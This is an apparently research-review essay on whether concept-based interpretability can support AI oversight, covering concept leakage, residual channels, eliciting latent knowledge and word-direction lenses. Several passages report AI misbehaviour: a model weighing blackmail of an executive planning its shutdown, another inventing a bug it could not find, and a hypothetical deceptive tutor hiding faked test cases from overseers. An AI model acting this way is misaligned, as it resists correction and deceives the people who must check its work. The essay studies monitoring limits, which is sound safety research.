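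(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|),

averaged over many predictions. Very different predictions can therefore score the same:

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0.875 |

Named concepts supply most of the logit in the first case but only an eighth of it in the second. A coverage of 0.876 is compatible with both because the metric gives unlabelled concepts the same credit as named ones. The metric can also understate the residual term. In the last row, the known and unknown contributions largely cancel, so the residual term supplies half of the logit, yet it counts for only an eighth of the total. A more useful report would give the average known share separately.

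Coverage rose during training and reached 0.893 after instruction training. We can't tell whether it would approach 1 in much larger models, because the prediction depends on which curve is fitted. Madsen and colleagues' fit against compute alone levelled off at 1.00 (interval 0.85 to 1.00). Their fit against model size and amount of data separately matched the results better and levelled off at 0.864 (interval 0.852 to 0.882), which would mean the residual term never goes away.

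Madsen and colleagues report that their other measures of interpretability also improve with scale, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is easy to achieve because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its test. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002.

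The measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts was 1.55, where lower is better. That is better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but much worse than the 0.62 predicted from size and data. It rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

A more informative measure checks whether each known concept's direction favours tokens that fit its name. An automated judge gave Steerling-8B an average of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with minor noise. In one pretraining experiment, the model stopped receiving the correct concept labels as part of the input to its output layer, and this score stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. The model's performance on ordinary tasks didn't change, so benchmark scores can't show whether the names still fit, which matters for concept leakage.

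### Where a superhuman concept would go

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as "a coherent unit of meaning that a human recognizes". By this definition, a superhuman concept can't be on the list of known concepts. If Steerling-8B had one, its direction would have to lie among the unknown concepts or in the residual term, unless it leaked into the activation of a named concept. Adding more names would help only after somebody understood the concept well enough to name it.

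"Unknown" here means unlabelled, and many of the unknown concepts are ordinary. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that the model formed by itself, including British spelling, typing errors, broken text encoding and the word "you" in six languages. People can therefore name some of what the model learns without labels, but these examples can't show how much is beyond human understanding, because a pattern is listed only if someone recognises it.

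A superhuman concept might also be missing from the final split. Suppose a much stronger model of this kind were choosing a chess move, and an early layer used a concept that no grandmaster has. By the last layer, perhaps only the chosen move would remain. The split could then attribute the move to a known concept for chess openings, with 100% coverage, and omit the concept that decided it. Madsen and colleagues say that their method doesn't make every part of the model understandable.

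## Does computation outside the named concepts defeat the safety purpose?

Computation outside the named concepts doesn't always defeat the safety purpose, but it means overseers can't rely on concept scores alone. A small unexplained part of a model can determine its behavior, and even a model with no unexplained part can carry unnamed information in the scores for its named concepts. Understanding a few familiar concepts, such as harm and deception, might be enough for oversight. But the scores for those concepts would have to reflect the facts and not just what people would believe, which is hard to guarantee.

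### Information that leaks into the named scores

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls concept leakage the most fundamental drawback of training on labelled concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using images of handwritten digits. They removed every four and five, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network learned to score each image on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second network learned to predict from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even.

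The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so the true labels contain no information about odd and even. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The extra information came from the exact values of the scores. A seven might get 0.02 for "is a four" and an eight 0.001. Both scores mean no, but a later network can tell them apart. A score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reveals something about where the image lies among the others. In this experiment, the "is a four" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most. Position along that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

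Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the first network before they trained the second, so nothing had rewarded the first for passing on information about odd and even. They also tried meaningless concepts, made by dividing the space of images at random. These leaked too, and adding more of them increased the leakage. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't fully prevent leakage, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

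Another of their experiments is closer to the dilemma because it leaves out a concept that the task needs. The data depend on three independent quantities, x, y and z, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. The network has a named score for whether x is positive and another for y, but none for z. Someone who knew only whether x and y were positive could answer correctly when the two had the same sign but would have to guess otherwise, so they could be right at most 75% of the time.

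The paper measures performance by the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The true answers for x and y give 0.875, but the network with two named scores reached 0.999. Its scores for x and y also encoded information about z, and each score alone predicted the sign of z at about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

If z stands for a concept that people lack, the network avoided the first horn of the dilemma and kept its performance. But it has no unaligned remainder where an overseer could look for the missing concept. The overseer would see only the familiar names x and y, and could wrongly conclude that the task requires nothing else.

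Giving the network a spare, unlabelled unit for z did not solve the problem. Over repeated runs the unit did not reliably learn z, and the named units still carried information about one another. Removing the correlations between concepts also failed in a separate test. Steerling-8B uses both remedies, through its unknown concepts and its independence loss, so neither can rule out leakage there.

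### A channel beside the concepts

Some designers deliberately add an unlabelled channel to hold whatever their list of concepts leaves out. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested such a design after deleting most of the concepts from their lists. They cut the 112 bird attributes to 22 and, for photographs of 50 classes of animal, 85 attributes to 9. The deleted concepts are ordinary, but they can stand in for concepts that people lack, because the task requires them and the model has no named variable for them.

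The table compares an ordinary network, a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concepts, and the new model, which adds 20 unlabelled variables.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concepts and unlabelled channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

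The strict bottleneck loses almost no accuracy with a full list of concepts. With a short list, it falls 17 points behind the ordinary network on birds and 24 on animals, and the unlabelled channel recovers the loss. A designer with a short list can therefore close the channel and lose accuracy, or open it and let the model use unnamed information.

The nine animal concepts can't account for the recovered accuracy. A linear classifier given their true values reached only 76.2%, while the model with the channel, which had to estimate those values from the photograph, reached 91.8%.

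The channel also makes the model harder to correct. If a user changes "curved beak" from yes to no, the channel may still hold evidence from the photograph that points to a curlew. Marcou and colleagues deal with this by modelling the concept scores and the channel as jointly normal variables, so that a correction to one moves the other. For one concept and one channel variable, the channel's mean shifts by

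(covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected score − predicted score).

With a covariance of 0.6 and a variance of 1, a user's correction that moves the score from −1 to 2 shifts the channel by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the covariance is zero, the channel doesn't shift.

They also added a training term that penalises the model when it gets the answer wrong after someone has corrected every concept. In a version with 500 channel variables and no such term, correcting the bird concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy, because the model was relying on the channel. With the term, accuracy rose strongly as concepts were corrected. The concept scores were about equally accurate in both versions, so accurate scores don't show that the rest of the model uses them.

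This makes the channel easier to override but no easier to read. Marcou and colleagues leave what it encodes to later work. They also cite a distinction between harmful leakage and benign leakage, which adds useful information while corrections still work. The distinction makes sense for someone who wants an accurate bird classifier they can correct, but an overseer who doesn't know that anything needs correcting still can't inspect the computation behind benign leakage.

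### High coverage doesn't bound influence

The residual term in Steerling-8B is also an unlabelled channel. The model's average coverage of 0.876 does not mean that this channel has little influence, because coverage measures how much of one token's logit comes from concepts, while the model's choice depends on the difference between logits.

Suppose a model of this kind is assessing a plan, and its next token will be either "safe" (A) or "unsafe" (B):

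| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 97% |
| Token B | 4.1 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 95% |
| A minus B | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14% |

Concepts account for about 95% or more of each logit. On the concepts alone, B would have the higher logit, 7.1 to 7.0. The residual term reverses this order, so the model calls the plan safe. If these are the only two candidates, the residual term raises the probability of "safe" from 47.5% to 62%.

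This happens because the concepts support both tokens almost equally, so most of their contribution cancels. The last row applies the coverage formula to the difference between the tokens. By that measure, concepts supply only 14% of what decides the answer, and that part favours the other token.

If we know the coverage for each token, it does limit how much the residual can affect the choice between tokens. If the contributions to a token's logit have a total size of T and the coverage is c, the residual contributes at most (1 − c)T. For two tokens with the same T and c, it can shift the difference between their logits by up to 2(1 − c)T. When T is 8 and c is 0.876, this shift is almost 2, which changes the odds between the tokens about sevenfold. The residual could not reverse a choice that the concepts favour by more than this, but it could reverse a closer one. An average coverage of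 0.876 over many predictions doesn't guarantee this limit, because coverage may be far lower on the few tokens that matter.

A better test would be to remove the residual term from the finished model and count how often the top token changes, especially where the answer has consequences.

### Layers before the concepts

Even if concepts accounted for the whole difference between two tokens, the explanation would leave out the earlier computation that made each concept active, because the split that Madsen and colleagues use comes after the last layer.

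Research on a different family of models, Anthropic's Claude, suggests how much this can leave out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in its activations would alter the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, then pass Jh through the output layer to get a ranked list of words for the activations h.

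The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers with the lens. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the representation of a spider helped produce the original answer.

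In the last few layers, the lens mostly finds the token the model is about to write. If Steerling-8B behaves similarly, its concept list might attribute the "8" to a concept for numbers and omit the spider. That omission wouldn't matter much in a question about legs, but it would if the missing step were a reason to mislead the user. But Steerling-8B has a different design and training method, so we can't assume that it discards as much by the end.

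Designers could add concept modules at several depths. But these would constrain intermediate steps as well as the final one, so they might reduce capability more than a single module near the output would.

### How much of the processing fits into words?

If most of a model's reasoning passed through representations that correspond to words, the rest would be less worrying. The most direct evidence on this comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found that about 25 word directions were typically active at any point in the layers they studied. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, leaving at least 90% that the lens could not put into words.

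That small part still had most of the effect on multi-step reasoning. For 90 questions like the one about the spider, the researchers built a direction for the unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The word part typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it for the word part of another concept changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the relevant word directions at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had passed through word directions later in the computation.

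Other processing hardly used the word directions. The researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the strongest setting, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgments.

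Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the human brain, where a person can describe a deliberate plan but not the circuits that adjust their posture. A grandmaster can often see a good move before being able to explain it. Likewise, a superhuman concept that an engine has learned over millions of games may be part of its automatic processing, where a word-based lens would miss it.

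We can't tell from the experiments whether this is so, because the researchers chose only questions whose intermediate steps have names, such as "spider" or "China". The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces little meaningful output in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as giving an approximate and incomplete picture of the representations the model reasons with.

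Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Researchers try to name the features afterwards, so the method doesn't depend on a vocabulary. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and the error can matter more than its size suggests. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI ran GPT-4 with activations rebuilt by an autoencoder that had 16 million features, and it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The autoencoder evidently missed something useful to GPT-4, but we can't tell from this result whether it missed unfamiliar concepts or many small details of familiar ones.

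A feature outside the word directions isn't necessarily mysterious, either. When Gurnee and colleagues compared autoencoder features with their lens, only a small fraction lined up with it, and the rest mostly handled syntax and low-level bookkeeping. Much of the 90% may therefore be unverbalised but routine. However, the comparison covers only the features the autoencoder found, not the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct.

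Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). Removing Sonnet 4.5's word directions hurt its performance in mathematics much less when it could write out the steps, which suggests that the text partly replaced its internal representations. This source of evidence may be getting weaker, because OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

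### Could the unexplained part carry the reasoning overseers fear?

On the most pessimistic view, a single unexplained channel would defeat the safety purpose, because it could carry the reasoning that overseers want to catch. The best-known argument for taking this view seriously is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the network must somehow have represented the tampering.

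Overseers could train a second network, the reporter, to determine from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is still there. They can supply reliable answers only for scenes that people can judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those scenes. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

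| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Gone | Present |

Only the last case separates them, and people can't label it correctly.

A human-aligned concept score has the same problem. If a network learns a unit called "diamond in the vault" from human labels, the unit may track either the diamond or what people would believe about it. In both cases, it would have a familiar name and perfect accuracy in training.

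Training may produce one or the other of the two depending on how closely the predictor's concepts match human ones. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* calls the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. The predictor might record what is at every point in space and have no variable for the diamond's location. Translation would then be easy, because the reporter would only have to check the points inside the vault. A larger mismatch might require a far more complicated translation. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a person would not recognise the AI's internal structures as abstractions at all.

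Preferring the simpler reporter may fail as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a model of a person, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. A reporter that translates what the predictor knows can keep growing until simulating a person is simpler. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes limiting the reporter's computing time as somewhat more promising, but gives ways that could fail too.

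Later proposals had similar problems. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit what people can see, so its answers would vary with the state without being translations of it.

These arguments show that good results on human labels can't establish that a concept score tracks the facts, but not that today's models learn human simulators. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, rejecting a method if they could describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from mismatched concepts, and said it might be 50% or 5%.

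The experiments on unlabelled channels support the pessimistic view only in part. Such a channel can carry enough information to decide a model's answers, as one did in the 500-variable bird model. But that channel carried ordinary information about birds, not a plan to deceive anyone. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word directions carried most of the multi-step reasoning they tested in Claude, which makes a long, entirely wordless plan less likely in those models. However, they note that a well-practised bad behaviour might not pass through words.

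### Which concepts do overseers need?

On a more hopeful view, overseers need only concepts they already have. If the reporter's output indicates that the diamond is gone, they can reject the plan without knowing how the thief took it.

Christiano and colleagues defend this view in the same report, under the name "narrow elicitation". They want correct answers only to questions that already make sense to people and have clear answers, and they accept that important events may happen beyond human understanding. They think this has a good chance of being enough to use powerful AI safely. They argue that people who remain alive, well and able to learn can deal with harder questions later, and that if it becomes unclear whether people are still alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

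The human concept doesn't have to be scientifically correct. In one of their examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma (bad air), while an AI system represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system should answer that miasma was present, because people use that word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. It should not give that answer if someone poisoned the guests. The system can give a useful answer without teaching anyone about viruses.

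This weakens the dilemma's sixth premise, that overseers can't assure safety unless they see the computation that determines a model's behaviour. An engine may guard the vault with concepts nobody understands, as long as overseers can reliably find out whether the diamond is there.

The Claude experiments offer some support. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI system down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words like "fake" and "test", the share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test,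 and overseers could discover this using words they already knew.

In another case, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" just before it wrote about adding the bug. A reader could see from these words that something was wrong without knowing more about the model's programming skills.

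These cases also show that a list of words can mislead. "Leverage" and "threatening" were active even though the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. The words may reflect its understanding of the situation, or an option it didn't take. A monitor that flagged every appearance of these words would raise many false alarms. The case studies also don't measure how often the lens misses a deception, because a missed deception would leave nothing to report.

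Another serious weakness of the hopeful view is its assumption that the scores track deception and harm themselves. They might track only the deception and harm that people can recognise, for the reason given in the vault example. Labelling a concept "deception" doesn't solve this, since a successful deception is one that the person providing the labels didn't notice.

The other weakness is harm that no familiar question would reveal. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed so skilfully that a viewer decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer wouldn't call any event along the way manipulation. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the viewer is alive, healthy and apparently thinking freely.

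They hope to handle such cases by comparison. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and after almost any of them would have thought little of a life spent on paperclips. The viewer's unusual conclusion suggests that someone selected the advertisement for its effect, even if nobody can explain how it worked. But the comparison requires reliable predictions about events that never happened, and the report leaves open whether an AI system could provide them. Unusual conclusions can also have innocent causes. If people could think clearly in only one kind of air, for example, the conclusions they reached in it would differ from those they reached in any other.

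### Measuring and penalising the remainder

Developers could instead try to keep the unexplained part small by penalising the model for using it during training. For instance, they could add μ‖ε‖² to the training error, where ε is the residual term and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

One problem is that a small remainder can still have a large influence. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplified word directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Variance scales with the square of length, so a remainder with 1% of the variance is typically a tenth as long as the whole. If the next layer amplified that remainder tenfold and left everything else unchanged, the remainder would have about as much effect as everything else combined.

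A penalty on the unlabelled channel can also move information instead of removing it. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with x, y and z, the network had no unlabelled channel, and it put the missing concept into the named scores. Concept coverage would have been 100%, but the explanation would still have been wrong. A developer who penalises only the unlabelled channel may therefore make the named scores harder to trust.

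Penalizing the influence of computation outside the named concepts seems more promising. The term that Marcou and colleagues added does this indirectly, by penalizing the model if its answer is still wrong after a person corrects its concepts. It did not clearly reduce accuracy. With 22 bird concepts, accuracy before any corrections was 68.2% with the term and 64.4% without it, and on the animal photographs the two versions were almost equal. But the model can still use computation outside the named concepts, so the term makes it easier to correct without ensuring that those concepts fully explain its output.

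Closing the channel outside the named concepts reduces capability, as it did for the strict bottlenecks with short concept lists and for the smaller version of Steerling. A list of human concepts omits superhuman ones by definition, so the size of the loss depends on how much of the model's performance comes from concepts that people lack. In chess that may be a modest share, if most of AlphaZero's new concepts are reweighted versions of familiar ones. No comparable estimate exists for language models.

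Overseers don't have to close the channel for every decision. They could run the output layer twice, with and without the residual term, and let the model act alone only if both versions give the same answer. In the example with the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", the versions would disagree and a person would review the plan. If they disagreed on 2% of a thousand decisions a day, people would review 20 a day. The check requires no extra training, and the model keeps its full ability wherever the versions agree. It would not catch leakage inside the named scores or a bad decision made in an earlier layer, so overseers would still need to test whether the "unsafe" score rises when a plan really is unsafe, using plans whose danger they can establish in some other way.

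## Can people learn the concepts they lack?

People can learn from machines at least some of what they don't already know. Professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs became available, and memorising moves doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. But researchers have tested the newest teaching methods mainly on AI models rather than people, and it is doubtful that people could learn fast enough to keep up with machines.

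Human knowledge, H, can grow, although the dilemma treats it as fixed. Suppose a birdwatcher learns to see the feather pattern that only the network had used. She can then label photographs with it, and developers can add it to the bottleneck as a 113th attribute. This moves the pattern from M−H to M∩H and raises the cap. But some model has to form the concept first, and a network restricted to 112 attributes may never do so. Learning from machines therefore requires at least one model that can form concepts nobody can yet name, which means accepting the second horn of the dilemma for a while.

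### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts because familiar words can mislead. Researchers once found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded them that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. A new word is also short enough to combine with others in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but consider it too cumbersome for regular use.

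Their method teaches a new word to a language model without changing the rest of the model. A language model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, and looks it up before the first layer. The researchers add a token w with a new embedding E and write prompts that contain it, such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt x comes with a preferred response y⁺ that shows the concept and a rejected response y⁻ that doesn't. Training then solves

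minimise over E the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

A loss that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities can improve even when the model becomes less likely to give the preferred response. For example, if the preferred response's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while the rejected one's falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the ratio improves tenfold. The researchers' later experiments add a term that rewards giving the preferred response a higher probability.

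Two of the first experiments taught Gemma, a small open model from Google, new words for human concepts. One word stood for keeping to a requested length. On the test questions, Gemma never met the limits of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words without the new word, but many of its responses did with it. The other word stood for variety, and was tested by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. The ordinary model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses included a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, whereas ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

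A third experiment used a new word to convey a concept from machine to human. Gemma wrote several responses to each question and scored them. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so the word came to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. A request for a good tiramisu recipe produced effusive language, and a request for a bad one produced a refusal. A reader could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores. People may not have known this about the model, but it isn't a superhuman concept, and the researchers didn't test whether readers could predict Gemma's scores.

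### Can a model explain its own new word?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in a newer Gemma model for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They never showed the model a definition, but when they asked it what the words meant, it described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

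Such a description could be made up, so they tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. The description's score is the share it closes of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The table gives averages over the seven concepts.

| What the prompt contained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
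| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's answers | 83% |
| The best of the model's synonyms | 39% |
| The model's first synonym | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, but a description can pass this test and still mislead a person. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap. Its instructions were to reply with things like a randomly selected word or a string of random characters. A judge would rate such replies as wrong, but someone who read the description would expect gibberish, whereas the word had been trained on incorrect answers.

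Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it meant nothing to people in this sense. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Two models can evidently share a meaning that people don't, so successfully explaining a concept to a model doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

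The study also included a concept closer to M−H: responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma produced such responses only 28% of the time, compared with 67% when the prompt used a trained word. The word lets a user control a property that is hard to describe, but the user doesn't learn from it what the property is.

### A model as teacher

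Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that the model teach through conversation. It would keep track of what the person knows and choose what to explain next. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help.

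The paper's example is a chess tutor built on a language model. A player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so the tutor introduces a named concept through puzzles at the edge of what the player understands, and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only its solutions to learn from. The tutor is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

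Kim and colleagues would measure the learner's progress with the prediction test described earlier. The score is how often the learner correctly guesses the concept's value, as computed from the machine, for a new input and output. It needs a baseline, because if only 10 of 100 positions show the concept, a player who always answers "absent" scores 90% without learning anything. If nobody can compute the concept's value, they suggest measuring a practical result instead, such as the player's chess rating.

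The teacher may be unreliable simply because it lacks accurate information about why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to teach the rules. The prediction test can expose a mistaken explanation if researchers compute f themselves instead of relying on the value the model reports.

A deceptive teacher is harder to catch. In the vault example, it could teach overseers to use the video to judge whether the diamond is there, then leave faked videos out of the test. Someone else should therefore choose the test cases, but they may not know which ones to include.

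Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and recommend inspecting a model's internals directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its activations. If the model attributes its answer to a concept, researchers can remove that concept and see whether the answer changes. They add that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. A tutor that knows what a person believes can also more easily give a false explanation that the person will accept.

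They expect researchers to use language models in place of human learners while developing these methods, because tests with people are slow and expensive. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, since a lesson that works on a language model may fail with people.

### What Go players learned

The best evidence on human learners outside chess comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

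*Computers and chess masters* cites a separate study by Choi and colleagues on the size of the change. The quality of decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

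A natural experiment supports the explanation that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. According to the same source, Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The army players may still have improved slightly.

Players may have improved by copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the share of human moves matching those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017. Because a program also scores the players' decisions, copying would raise their scores even if they understood nothing. According to Scientific American, Shin and colleagues found that memorised sequences could not fully explain the better decisions and were unlikely to explain the new moves. Players seem to have learned something they could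 use in unfamiliar positions, which could be new concepts, a greater willingness to experiment, or both.

Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows how hard it is to tell whether people understand an idea or only use it. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, but players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that the move shocked players but is now part of Go knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues write that people still don't understand the general concept behind it. Both can be true, because a player may accept the move in similar positions without knowing what else the idea applies to.

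The players learned from what the programs did, without anyone first finding a concept inside a network. That is encouraging for teaching, but it also means nobody can say which concepts moved from M−H to M∩H.

Human Go players remain far behind the best programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. This estimate is rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs. Learning from a superhuman system can clearly improve human play without closing most of the gap.

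### Are some concepts beyond human reach?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how neural networks behave. An alien concept is one that nobody could translate into human terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, or most of it in the weak version. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for later work to define. Without a definition the conjecture is hard to refute, because its defenders could place any system with an alien concept outside the class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that they offer no arguments for its truth.

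The main argument in its favour is that people and machines learn about the same world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out elsewhere in the paper that a model can handle new cases only by learning regularities in its training data, which come from regularities in the world. For example, waterbirds tend to share webbed feet and wet habitats, so grouping them helps any learner make predictions. One version of this idea is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, a useful machine concept usually corresponds to something real, which people could discover too.

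Go supports part of this argument. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences people use, then came to prefer new ones that top players now study. The shared structure of the game led the program to human knowledge and then past it. So convergence explains well what people and machines already have in common, but it is less reassuring about M−H, the concepts on which people haven't yet converged with machines.

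Models don't always converge with one another either. Separately trained versions of AlphaZero preferred different replies in the same opening, and vision models represented the THINGS photographs quite differently before researchers fitted them to human judgments. Hewitt and colleagues add that people can't reason about adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a model to make drastic mistakes, and they expect superhuman systems to widen the gap in understanding. Adversarial examples show that models respond to patterns people miss, but people might learn to find those patterns with the right instruments.

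Memory and speed are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the network identifies a species by whether a feather has an even number of dark barbs (the feather's fine branches). The rule fits in one sentence, but counting 2,000 barbs at one per second would take a person over half an hour. A simple tool could count them for us.

Suppose instead that the network adds up 5,000 weak cues, each with its own weight, and no shorter rule works as well. At five seconds per cue, a person could do the sum in about seven hours and get the right species, but would still have little idea what the next bird would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, finding a shorter explanation that still predicts the data. By that standard, this second concept would be close to alien, even though every step is simple arithmetic.

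The amount of training also matters. A professional who played a thousand games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days of self-play. A good teacher can speed up learning by choosing instructive examples, but some concepts may depend on many small differences that no short selection would reveal.

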